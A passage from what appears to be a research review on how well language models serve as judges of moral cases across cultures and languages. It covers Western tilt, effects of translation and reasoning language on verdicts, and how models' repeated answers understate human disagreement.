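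The model rated dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes and claiming benefits dishonestly as close to "never justifiable" for almost every country, and its answers were harsher than those of most populations. A judge like this could produce false counterexamples to a lenient principle about fare-dodging, even with a Western reference population. The model was generally more accepting of political violence than people were.

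Populations differ widely on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, but the model's answers stayed within the range typical of Western countries. They therefore differed much more from the answers of people outside the West. Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the model was stricter or more lenient than people there, so the direction of the difference is unclear.

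### Groups within one country

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the United States, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives weight all five more equally. Researchers can therefore use the theory to look for a political tilt in a model's verdicts.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions for a study published in 2015. Each describes an act that violates one moral foundation, violates liberty, or only breaks a social convention. For example, a teenage boy laughs at an amputee on the subway (care), and an employee jokes with competitors about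 how badly his company did last year (loyalty). The models rated each act from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong".

The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The gap was widest for loyalty.

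This matters for a search that tests the principle that harmless acts are never wrong. One of the purity cases is a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. Like the family that eats its dog, he harms no one, so people who condemn him reject the principle's verdict. If the judge rates such acts as less wrong than the public does, the search will miss counterexamples that the public would accept. The same tilt could produce false counterexamples to a principle that puts loyalty above fairness.

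For nearly every company, Kirgis found that larger and more capable models were further from the American average than smaller ones. This finding comes from a plot that reduces all the ratings to two dimensions, so it is less certain than the differences in average ratings. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on few questions and a single human sample. That sample also predates the models by about ten years, and Americans' views may have changed since. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so it can't show whether the trend has continued in later ones.

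By contrast, the models in an older study, *AI Psychometrics*, put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. Either models have changed since then or the questionnaires measure different things. The older study's questionnaire asked how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, rather than how bad particular acts are, and Kirgis cites work by Nunes and colleagues in which models answered the two kinds inconsistently. Ratings of particular acts are better evidence about a judge, since a judge rates acts. But Kirgis compared the models with the average American, not with liberals and conservatives separately, so the study shows that the models lean liberal without showing that they match liberals.

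There is much less evidence about class, age and sex. The correlations that Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 for men, women and different age groups were too similar to show that the model matched one group better than another. The comparisons with the World Values Survey use national averages, which combine the answers of people of different classes. In the interviews about the dog story, class mostly mattered more than city. A model whose answers are closest to the American average could still resemble university students in Philadelphia more than their poorer neighbours, and a comparison of countries would not reveal it.

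### A model's own verdict and its estimate of a nation's

All these studies asked models for their own answers. A researcher can instead ask a model what people in Nigeria think about divorce. The model might estimate Nigerian opinion correctly even if its own verdict is very Western. If so, a search could get better verdicts by asking the model what a particular group thinks.

In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared language models' estimates of moral views in different countries with World Values Survey and Pew data. For open models, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two versions of a sentence, such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". OpenAI does not release these probabilities for its chat models, so the team asked those models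 for a number between −1 and 1. Across all countries and topics in the World Values Survey, the correlation with public opinion was 0.50 for GPT-4o and close to zero or negative for several open models.

A later study from the same university got much better results. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) told each of 20 models to recall a country's social norms, reason step by step about whether people there would accept the behaviour, and then give a number. They averaged five answers. GPT-4o's correlation with the World Values Survey was now 0.89, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached 0.90.

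However, a model can score well on this test even if its answers don't reflect how countries differ. People nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce, so much of the variation in the survey is between topics. If 70% of it were, a model that gave the worldwide average for each topic, whatever country the prompt named, would have a correlation of √0.70, or about 0.84. Separate figures for each region are more informative. The average correlation across the 20 models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world.

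Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari also tested models' estimates of national moral views in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They had 90,802 people in 48 countries rate statements about six moral values, including care, equality, authority and purity, on a five-point scale. They then asked several GPT models how the average person in each country would answer, repeating each question ten times, for a total of 103,680 responses. They measured the overall error for each country as the distance between the estimated and actual averages across the six values (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

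The models overestimated the moral concern of people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in others, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To check whether using English caused the errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and questioned the models in those languages, but the underestimates remained. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality, gave the same pattern in data from 63 countries.

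The 90,802 people took the survey online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours. Dolan reports that the team adjusted the results for age and sex, which would not remove a difference in education. If the less educated people whom the survey missed care more about purity than those who took it, the models underestimate concern for purity by even more than the study suggests.

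A model's moral verdicts and its estimates of people's moral views can be wrong in opposite directions. In Kirgis's study, the models rated violations of authority less harshly than Americans did. In the study of national estimates, models overestimated how much people in Western countries care about authority. Differences between the questionnaires may explain part of the contrast, but a researcher can't infer one kind of error from the other.

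The prompt also has to name the reference population. Atari and colleagues asked their model to list ten ways "an average person" might describe themselves. The answers were mostly personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, which are typical of how people in WEIRD societies describe themselves. People elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. A prompt that asks what "people" or "a reasonable person" would think of a case may therefore produce an estimate of Western opinion. Naming Morocco in the prompt at least identifies the intended population, though the estimates for Morocco, among other countries, were poor.

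### Possible causes of the tilt

The most common explanation is the training text. People in rich countries produce much of the text on the internet, mostly in English, while about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, according to a United Nations estimate cited by Atari and colleagues. In their data, countries where more people use the internet resembled the model more (a correlation of 0.69). Zewail and colleagues found signs that models estimate moral values more accurately for countries with a freer press. Both findings fit the explanation, but they can't establish that the text is the cause, because internet use and press freedom also tend to be higher in countries that are wealthy or have Western institutions.

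Zhou and colleagues attribute BLOOM's weaker tilt towards Western countries to its multilingual training, but BLOOM also differs from GPT-3.5 in age, design and later training. BLOOM may just answer more erratically. A model that picked answers at random would show little or no tilt, because it would not systematically resemble any country. In the first of the two Utrecht studies, BLOOM's estimates of national opinion had a correlation of −0.05 with the survey, no better than chance. Those were estimates rather than the model's own answers, but they are a reason to doubt that its weaker tilt reflects a wider knowledge of cultures.

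A second explanation is that the people who rate a model's answers shape its moral views. After the initial training on text, developers typically have people compare the model's answers, then train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If most raters are Western, the model could learn their moral views. Atari has suggested this as a partial cause, alongside the training text. None of the studies here tested it by varying the raters.

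Developers also train models to avoid offensive content, and some write down principles for a model to follow. Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to cluster together, OpenAI's especially, which suggests that something in each company's methods matters, possibly the later training or the selection of text. Kirgis also suggests, though this remains a guess, that models rate disloyalty leniently because developers train them to be honest, and loyalty often conflicts with honesty. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year, for instance, may only be telling the truth.

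To separate these causes, a researcher could ask one model the same moral questions before and after training it on raters' preferences, or train two models that differ only in the text they learn from. Mohammadi and colleagues made a similar comparison between BLOOM and BLOOMZ, a version with extra training in following instructions. But they obtained a usable score for BLOOM only on the World Values Survey and for BLOOMZ only on the Pew questions. The BLOOMZ model was also far smaller, so we can't infer anything about the effect of the extra training from this comparison.

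### Whether the tilt is real

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue that many claims about a model's culture reflect the design of the test. They tested three assumptions on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The first assumption is stability, meaning that a model's apparent culture stays the same when only the format of a question changes. Khan and colleagues took 180 survey questions with data from 15 countries, reversed the order of the answer options, and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical variation between countries, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

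They also had models compare job applicants' cover letters expressing contrasting values. Requiring a reason before the rating had a large effect (0.77) when the letters contrasted long-term and short-term outlooks, but almost none (0.015) when they contrasted attitudes to hierarchy. Models' answers to moral questions also depend on format. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about those choices cannot be upheld.

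The second assumption is that a model that matches a culture on some issues will match it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, and checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only one or two, the groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This was true of data from both people and models, so the problem is with short questionnaires in general.

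The third is that a prompt can steer a model into a given culture's outlook. When the team told models to answer from a particular country's perspective, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times, so people in different countries still answered more like each other, on average, than the models answered like people. This result applies to models that play a role, not to models that estimate how many people hold a view.

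Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The apparent ranking depended on forcing the model to choose. It favoured some countries when given four answer options with no neutral one, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when a neutral fifth option was added.

These tests do not refute every finding of a cultural tilt, and Khan and colleagues say the tests do not show that such evaluations are worthless. Random effects of format would hide a tilt rather than create one. If they made up half of the variance in a model's scores, each country's correlation with the model would be multiplied by about √0.5, so 0.80 would become 0.57 and 0.50 would become 0.35. The countries would stay in the same order. Random effects therefore can't easily explain why, across 262 variables, a model's resemblance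 to a country falls so steadily with that country's cultural distance from the United States.

Systematic effects are more worrying, because a format that pushes a model towards "agree" will make it seem to resemble countries where people agree more often. But a single format bias is unlikely to explain all the findings, since the Western tilt has appeared with different formats, measures and models, and the poorer estimates for non-Western countries have appeared with several questionnaires. Kirgis's main result also holds up fairly well, because a format that made every rating harsher would not make models harsher about cruelty but more lenient about disloyalty.

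More precise claims are less certain, including the exact size of any gap, small differences between models, and the finding that Uruguay is among the countries whose moral views are closest to the model's. GPT-4o's correlation with national opinion was 0.50 in one study and 0.89 in another that used the same survey but asked the questions differently.

A search for counterexamples is more exposed to these effects than a survey because it acts on individual verdicts, while a survey averages over hundreds of questions. If the judge rates the dog story as wrong when "wrong" is the first option and as acceptable when "wrong" is the second, the order of the options determines whether the program revises the principle, whichever country the model resembles on average.

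## How the language of a question changes the verdict

Translating a case can reverse a judge's verdict, just as reordering the answer options can. A change of language alters many verdicts, but the new ones are often no closer to those of the people who speak the language. So far, then, the evidence is mostly against using translation as an easy way to fit a judge to almost any reference population. That would work only if a model answered a Hindi prompt, for example, as most Hindi speakers would.

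### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran the widest test in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024). They wrote 460 short dilemmas based on the Moral Machine's accidents with self-driving cars and used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages. In a typical one, the choice is between saving a boy and saving an elderly man. They gave every dilemma, with the options in both orders, to 19 models that are now old, including GPT-4 and several versions of Meta's Llama.

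In each language, a model's answers yield six preferences. These are the shares of dilemmas in which it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. Write *m*ₖ for the model's share on preference *k* and *h*ₖ for the share in the Moral Machine's human data. The distance between model and people is

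*D* = √[Σ(*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²],

which reaches its maximum of √6, or about 2.45, if all six shares lie at opposite extremes.

Few models came close to matching people's preferences. Averaged over languages, only three models, all versions of Llama, had a distance below 0.6. A model would have a distance of 0.6 if it missed every preference by about 24 percentage points. GPT-4o Mini did worst, at 1.45, because it tended to choose the same side.

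The measure penalizes a model that always chooses the majority's option, even though it predicts every modal verdict correctly. Suppose people choose the first option 75% of the time on all six preferences. A model that always chose that option would have a distance of √(6 × 0.25²), or 0.61, the same as a model that tossed a coin. A judge can therefore have a large distance while siding with the majority, or a small distance while getting particular cases wrong.

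The models' preferences varied a good deal between languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose preferences were closest to people's, Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups by how similar the model's answers were. Dutch fell into a group with Georgian, Somali and Tamil, in which the model gave animals' lives more weight than in the other groups. English shared a group with Arabic, Finnish and Chinese, while German was in a third. If prompting a model in a language drew out the intuitions of that language's speakers, Dutch speakers would have more in common with Somali speakers than with German speakers.

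Wording alone probably explains some of this variation. The team also tested two Llama models on five rewordings of the dilemmas in each of 14 languages. At least four of the five versions produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases. In the rest, at least two versions differed from the most common answer, even though the language was the same.

The models did not do worse in languages with few speakers, though researchers often find that models do. For every model, the correlation between distance and number of speakers was between −0.07 and 0.09. Llama 3.1 70B had a distance of 0.58 in both English and Icelandic, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. However, a language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much of its text a model has learned from. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but a small share of the text on the internet.

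Another weakness in the comparison with people is that the Moral Machine's data are sorted by country and the models' answers by language, so the team had to match the two. Where a country has several languages, they suggest weighting each by its number of first-language speakers. But their list gives only English for Ghana and only French for Senegal, although most people in both countries grow up speaking another language. A Spanish prompt also produces a single set of answers for Spain, Mexico and Peru, so even a perfect match in Spanish would not show which of these populations the model had matched.

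### Comparing answers with a language's own speakers

A more direct test compares a model's answers in a language with the judgments of people who speak it. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked ten American and ten Chinese models the World Values Survey's 19 questions about whether actions are justifiable, in English and Chinese. They measured how similar the models' answers were to those of thousands of individual Americans and Chinese people, on a scale that works like the correlation *r*.

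Even when the team compared Chinese people with a model's answers in Chinese, and Americans with its answers in English, the models' similarity to the Americans was 0.30 higher. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Across all conditions, matching the survey's language to a participant's nationality raised similarity by just 0.04. The main comparison leaves out five models that refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

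Changing the language of a question can move a model's answers in an unexpected direction. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a questionnaire about moral foundations in eight languages. According to Haslett and colleagues, the models put more weight on purity in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. The models' usual Western tilt includes giving purity too little weight, so if a Chinese prompt reduced that tilt, one would expect it to raise the purity ratings.

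In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on dilemmas that speakers of six languages had judged in their own language. They scored the models' agreement with the majority by F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

| Language of dilemmas and annotators | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
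| Hindi | 0.32 |

If the two answers were equally common, a model that gave the same answer to every dilemma would score about 0.33, so the models predicted the Hindi speakers' verdicts very poorly. The models may read Hindi less well than English, or the Hindi speakers may have disagreed more among themselves, which would make their majority harder for any judge to predict. Bad translation can't be the reason, because nobody translated these dilemmas.

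On a separate set of dilemmas with Chinese answers, the models did better in English than in the original Chinese, and best in Russian, though the differences were small. A researcher who wants to predict Chinese verdicts can't assume that a Chinese prompt will work best.

Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons the most accurate model gave for its choices. In five of the six languages, these reasons were mostly about consequences. In Hindi they were mostly about duty, which may fit South Asian moral traditions, but the model's choices also matched people's least in Hindi. Across the models, choices had little connection with the moral values of the people who had judged the dilemmas. For example, how much those people cared about preventing harm did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language.

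### The story and the reasoning

Many models reason in writing before giving a verdict. When a researcher translates a case into Chinese, the model often reasons in Chinese too, and either change could alter the verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separates the two effects by also testing mixed conditions, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning.

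In one dilemma, a man's girlfriend of six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant. His wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. The verdict on the parents depended on the language of the reasoning, not the language of the story.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Story in Chinese | Wrong | Not wrong |

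Write *Y*(*s*, *r*) for the result when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*, with E for English and C for Chinese. The effect of the story's language is the average change when only the story is translated:

Δ(story) = ½ [ |*Y*(C, E) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(E, C)| ].

The effect of the reasoning language is the average change when only the reasoning switches:

Δ(reasoning) = ½ [ |*Y*(E, C) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(C, E)| ].

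If "wrong" counts as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, the paternity dilemma gives Δ(story) = ½(0 + 0) = 0 and Δ(reasoning) = ½(1 + 1) = 1.

*Y* is the percentage of stories in which the model finds the narrator in the wrong. For Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, *Y* on stories from Reddit was 54.9% with everything in English, 33.7% with only the reasoning in Chinese, 57.4% with only the story in Chinese, and 30.9% with both in Chinese. The average size of the change in *Y* was therefore ½(2.5 + 2.8), or about 2.7 percentage points, when the story's language was switched (Δ(story)), and ½(21.2 + 26.5), or about 24 points, when the reasoning's language was switched (Δ(reasoning)).

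Li and colleagues used 847 stories from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. They tested 13 models, nine of them in all four conditions. Two of the others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to, so a model may still reason in English when its prompt is translated. Across the nine models, Δ(reasoning) averaged 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and 6.9 on the Chinese ones, while Δ(story) averaged 3.5 and 3.3.

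The two-to-one ratio is less certain than these figures suggest. On the Reddit stories, the percentages listed for each model average about 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the language of the question. Among the six models that nearly always reasoned in English when told to, the corresponding effects were 5.2 and 3.5 points across both sets. The reasoning language had the larger average effect in every version.

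Nearly all the models were more lenient than people. Reddit users found the narrator in the wrong in 53.6% of the stories, while the models did so in 39.6% on average. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 50% and 29.7%. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the team derived the Chinese baseline from answers to multiple-choice questions, so neither baseline describes a national population. Switching both the story and the reasoning from English to Chinese moved 12 of the 13 models further from the Chinese baseline, although it should have moved them closer if Chinese prompts gave access to Chinese intuitions.

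These averages also understate how many single verdicts changed. On the Reddit stories, changing only the story's language reversed about 18% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning language reversed about the same share. Changing the story's language moved verdicts in both directions, so its effects largely cancelled out in the average, while changing the reasoning to Chinese mostly turned "wrong" into "not wrong". For a search, the language of the story therefore matters about as much as the language of the reasoning.

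The reasoning language may not cause the leniency. To make a model reason in Chinese, the team told it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so the model may have been playing a role. When Ernie was told to reason in English about the Chinese stories, it never did, by the team's measure, yet its share of "wrong" verdicts still rose from 31.5% to 43.6%. Either the instruction or the language of the final explanation must have made the difference.

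The team also told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. This removed between 12% and 33% of the reversals, which suggests that role-play is only part of the explanation. But with 30 stories, the drop for two of the three models was about one story each.

Translation may have contributed too. Li and colleagues had asked for natural, culturally adapted versions, and in one story YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. When they repeated the experiment on eight models using Google Translate, the reasoning language again had more than twice the effect of the story's language. But the overall shift towards leniency fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, so its size may depend on the translation.

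### Cases that leave facts out

A model may also fill in missing facts differently in different languages. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested this with cases about bribery, tax evasion and similar acts. For example, whether it is wrong to pay an official for a permit might depend on whether the state issues permits to people who don't pay. Powdthavee wrote 15 cases in which institutions had clearly failed, 15 matching cases that left it unclear whether they had, and nine private dilemmas, such as whether to deceive a friend. Six models rated them from 1 to 5 in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali.

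The languages diverged more on the ambiguous cases than on the private dilemmas (*p* = 0.007). The main prediction was that they would also diverge more on the ambiguous cases than on the explicit ones. The difference was in that direction but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). The ambiguous cases had only a literal translation, while the others had a literal and a freer one. For those other cases, averaging over two translations could have reduced the differences between languages.

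In some of the ambiguous cases, the models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali, but the differences between languages were small. Even the most variable ambiguous case had a standard deviation of 0.34 points across languages. Stricter ratings in Danish and Japanese would be expected if each language carried assumptions about how well its speakers' institutions work. Across all nine languages, however, the correlation between differences in ratings and differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom was 0.16, which was not significant. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to leave Chinese out only after seeing the data.

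If the explanation is right, some disagreements between verdicts in different languages are about facts, like the disagreement over widows who eat fish. Adding a sentence about how the permit office works would then make the Danish and Bengali verdicts converge.

### People answering in a foreign language

People's verdicts can change with the language too. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave 725 native speakers of Spanish or English two trolley problems, either in their native language or in the other one, which they had learned later. In Footbridge, 18% would push the man when reading in their native language and 44% when reading in the foreign one. In Switch, the language made almost no difference, with 81% willing to divert the trolley in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

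Native English speakers were more willing to push the man when asked in Spanish, and native Spanish speakers were more willing when asked in English, so the culture associated with the language was not the cause. Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern of verdicts but a weaker emotional reaction in both problems, so weaker emotion could not explain why only the Footbridge verdicts changed. They think people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language.

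Later research suggests that the effect is usually much smaller. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found a very small effect, and only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish well since childhood.

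Li and colleagues note the resemblance to their own results, in which models also became more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. The comparison is loose, because accepting that one person should die to save five is different from excusing someone in a family quarrel, and a model doesn't have a native language in the way a person does.

The effect also has a practical consequence for anyone who checks a judge against people. Suppose refusing to push counts as rejecting the verdict of the principle that one should always save the greatest number. By a three-quarters standard, Footbridge is then a counterexample in the native-language group, where 82% refused, but a split case in the foreign-language group, where 56% did. An English-language survey of people who learned English at school could therefore give the wrong share for their country, even with a perfect sample.

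### When translation reverses a proposed counterexample

Suppose a search program is testing the principle that people may attach any condition to help they do not owe. If the parents in the paternity dilemma owe the girlfriend nothing, the principle implies that their demand is not wrong. When the judge reasons in English, it finds the demand wrong, so the program records a counterexample and rewrites the principle. When the same judge reasons in Chinese, it does not find the demand wrong, and the program keeps the principle. Neither verdict is evidence of what most Americans or most Chinese people think of the parents.

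The reversal also doesn't make the dilemma a split case. It may be that 90% of people in both countries would condemn the parents and the judge is wrong in Chinese, or that the two countries differ and the judge is right in both languages. We can only find out which by collecting verdicts from people.

If translating a question reverses the judge's verdict more often than the two populations disagree, some of the reversals must be errors. Suppose translation reverses the verdict on 18 of 100 cases, but the most common verdicts in the two populations differ on only 10. Then on at least 8 cases the populations agree but the judge's verdict changes, so the judge must be wrong in one of the languages.

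Getting the same verdict in every language is not evidence of worldwide agreement either. A judge with one set of opinions and a perfect command of every language would never change its verdict, however much the speakers of those languages disagreed. If it held the opinions of an average American, it would give the American verdict in each of 107 languages.

A researcher should reword the case several times in the original language before treating a reversal as a sign of cultural difference. If rewording alone changes the verdict, the verdict was already unstable. Someone who reads both languages should check that the two versions describe the same events, and the case should state any fact that readers might otherwise assume. If the verdict still depends on the language, the program should leave the principle unchanged until people from the reference population have judged the case in their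 native language.

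## How disagreement among people disappears from the judge's answer

Even a perfect prediction of a population's most common verdict doesn't show how many people share it. Repeating the question rarely reveals that number, because a language model tends to give the same verdict each time. On cases that divide people, models' answers are much less divided than people's, and their reasons are less varied. Adding randomness to a model can bring its average answers closer to people's, but this doesn't show that its answers distinguish divisive cases from clear ones.

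### Why a model repeats its verdict

A language model produces text piece by piece. It computes a score for every possible next piece and turns the scores into probabilities. If a prompt allows only the answers "wrong" and "not wrong", with scores *a* and *b*, then

P("wrong") = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/*T*)).

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If *a* − *b* = 2, the model answers "wrong" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. At 0, it always gives the higher-scoring answer. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 to make the results reproducible will therefore get one verdict per case, however divided people are.

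Even at a temperature of 1, the formula doesn't require the probability to match the share of people who would answer "wrong", and training on raters' preferences may make the two differ. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "wrong" and 40% prefer "not wrong". A model that always answers "wrong" gives the answer a rater prefers 60% of the time. A model that answers "wrong" 60% of the time would do so only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so training for approval favours always answering "wrong".

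The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite Kirk and colleagues' finding that training on human feedback significantly reduces the variety of a model's output. They also cite Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, who found that GPT-3.5 gave the same answer nearly every time to several nuanced social science questions. Suchecki and Florès warn that these findings don't establish why newer models' answers vary so little. The Decoder describes a 2023 study by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues in which most models showed no clear preference in ambiguous moral scenarios, but GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 did. The researchers attributed the agreement between these commercial models to preference training.

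A model can also turn a moderate human preference into a near certainty. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared GPT-4's choices with the Moral Machine's human data. On the experiment's measure, Δ, people's preferences for saving humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones were about 0.6, or 80% of choices, since (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. GPT-4's were above 0.9, or more than 95%. For sparing pedestrians who cross legally, Δ was 0.3 for people and 0.6 for GPT-4, or 65% and 80%. If agreement requires three-quarters of choices, people are split on sparing legal crossers, but GPT-4's answers would count as agreement.

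*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how moral it would be to hand an employee over to smugglers to save the lives of the other employees. Participants were split, with 29.7% giving the lowest score and 33% giving a 5 or more. ChatGPT gave a 2 and Anthropic's Sonnet a 3.

### Many answers from one system

Some researchers ask a model the same question many times and treat the answers as if they came from different people. This is called repeated sampling. Write *q* for the model's probability of answering "wrong", *s* for the share of the reference population that would, and *q̂* for the share of "wrong" answers in *n* repetitions. The expected squared error is

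E[(*q̂* − *s*)²] = (*q* − *s*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*.

More repetitions reduce only the second term. Suppose *q* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.55. After 1,000 repetitions, *q̂* will be close to 95%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.7 percentage points. As an estimate of *s*, it will still be off by about 40 points, because the standard error reflects only how precisely the researcher has measured the model.

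Surveying more people improves accuracy because one person's misreading or strict upbringing usually doesn't affect the next person's answer. But a model that misreads a case is likely to misread it the same way each time. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, describe extra answers from one model as "repeated samples from one system" rather than as additional independent respondents.

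Suchecki and Florès measured how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. They gave models the profiles of 14,000 participants in a European survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. Profiles explained only about a fifth of the variation in people's answers, so people with the same profile still differed a great deal. When a model answered a question repeatedly with the same profile, the variation among its answers was only 12% as large as this remaining human variation. The questions covered subjects such as trust, politics and religion, so the figure may differ for moral cases.

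Using several models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of *k* models are equally large and have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging the models is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. For sixteen models and a correlation of 0.9, that is 16/14.5, or about 1.1. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found a similarly small benefit in survey estimates from sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. It expressed the accuracy of an estimate as an equivalent number of real respondents. After a statistical adjustment, the best model alone was worth 21.7 respondents, and all sixteen together were worth 22.7.

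### The gap on everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' repeated answers to moral dilemmas with many people's judgments of the same dilemmas. They took the dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but declined because they had two children to support. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments.

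Write *h*ᵢ for the share of people who found the behaviour in dilemma *i* acceptable, and *m*ᵢ for the share of a model's answers that did. The team asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, and defined the gap as

Δᵢ = |*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ|.

They tested ten models, all now old, at a temperature of 1. They also tried telling the model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender, or as one with scores for age, gender and politics that they had inferred from commenters' activity. The last method used a panel of several models, with each answer coming from one of them.

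| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Panel of models | 0.22 |
| GPT models | 0.25 |
| Claude models | 0.28 |
| Personas with inferred traits | 0.27 |
| Personas with sampled age and gender | 0.29 |

The other models mostly did worse, with gaps of up to 0.34. Using personas did no better than asking a GPT model a plain question. The panel did best, perhaps because its models' opposite verdicts on a dilemma offset one another, making the combined answers less one-sided.

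Even a judge that ignored disagreement entirely could have a gap of 0.25. If *c* is the majority share, the fraction of people who gave the more common verdict, then a judge that always reports the majority verdict has a gap of 1 − *c*. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas fall into five groups of nearly equal size, with majority shares from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0, so *c* averages about 0.75 and this judge's gap averages about 0.25. A judge that tossed a coin would have a gap of *c* − 0.5, which also averages about 0.25.

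The average alone therefore can't distinguish GPT models from a coin or from an always-majority judge. The most divisive dilemmas can.

| Judge | Gap near an even split | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Panel of models | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Always the majority verdict | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The figures for the coin and the always-majority judge assume a majority share of 0.55. If people split 50 to 50, a gap of 0.34 means the model's answers split 84 to 16, so the GPT models were much closer on these dilemmas to a judge with a fixed verdict than to a divided population.

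The models matched people better on clearer dilemmas, but probably not as well as an always-majority judge would have. If the GPT models' gap fell steadily from 0.34 and averaged 0.25, it would have been about 0.16 in the clearest group, compared with 0.05 for the always-majority judge. In that case, the models would sometimes have given the minority's verdict even when more than 90% of people agreed.

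Chance accounts for some of the gap. Each dilemma has about 32 human judgments (51,776 divided by 1,618), so near an even split the human share has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/32), or about 0.09. The model also answered about 32 times, so its share has a similar error. A judge with exactly the right probability would still have an average gap of about 0.10 on such dilemmas, far below 0.34.

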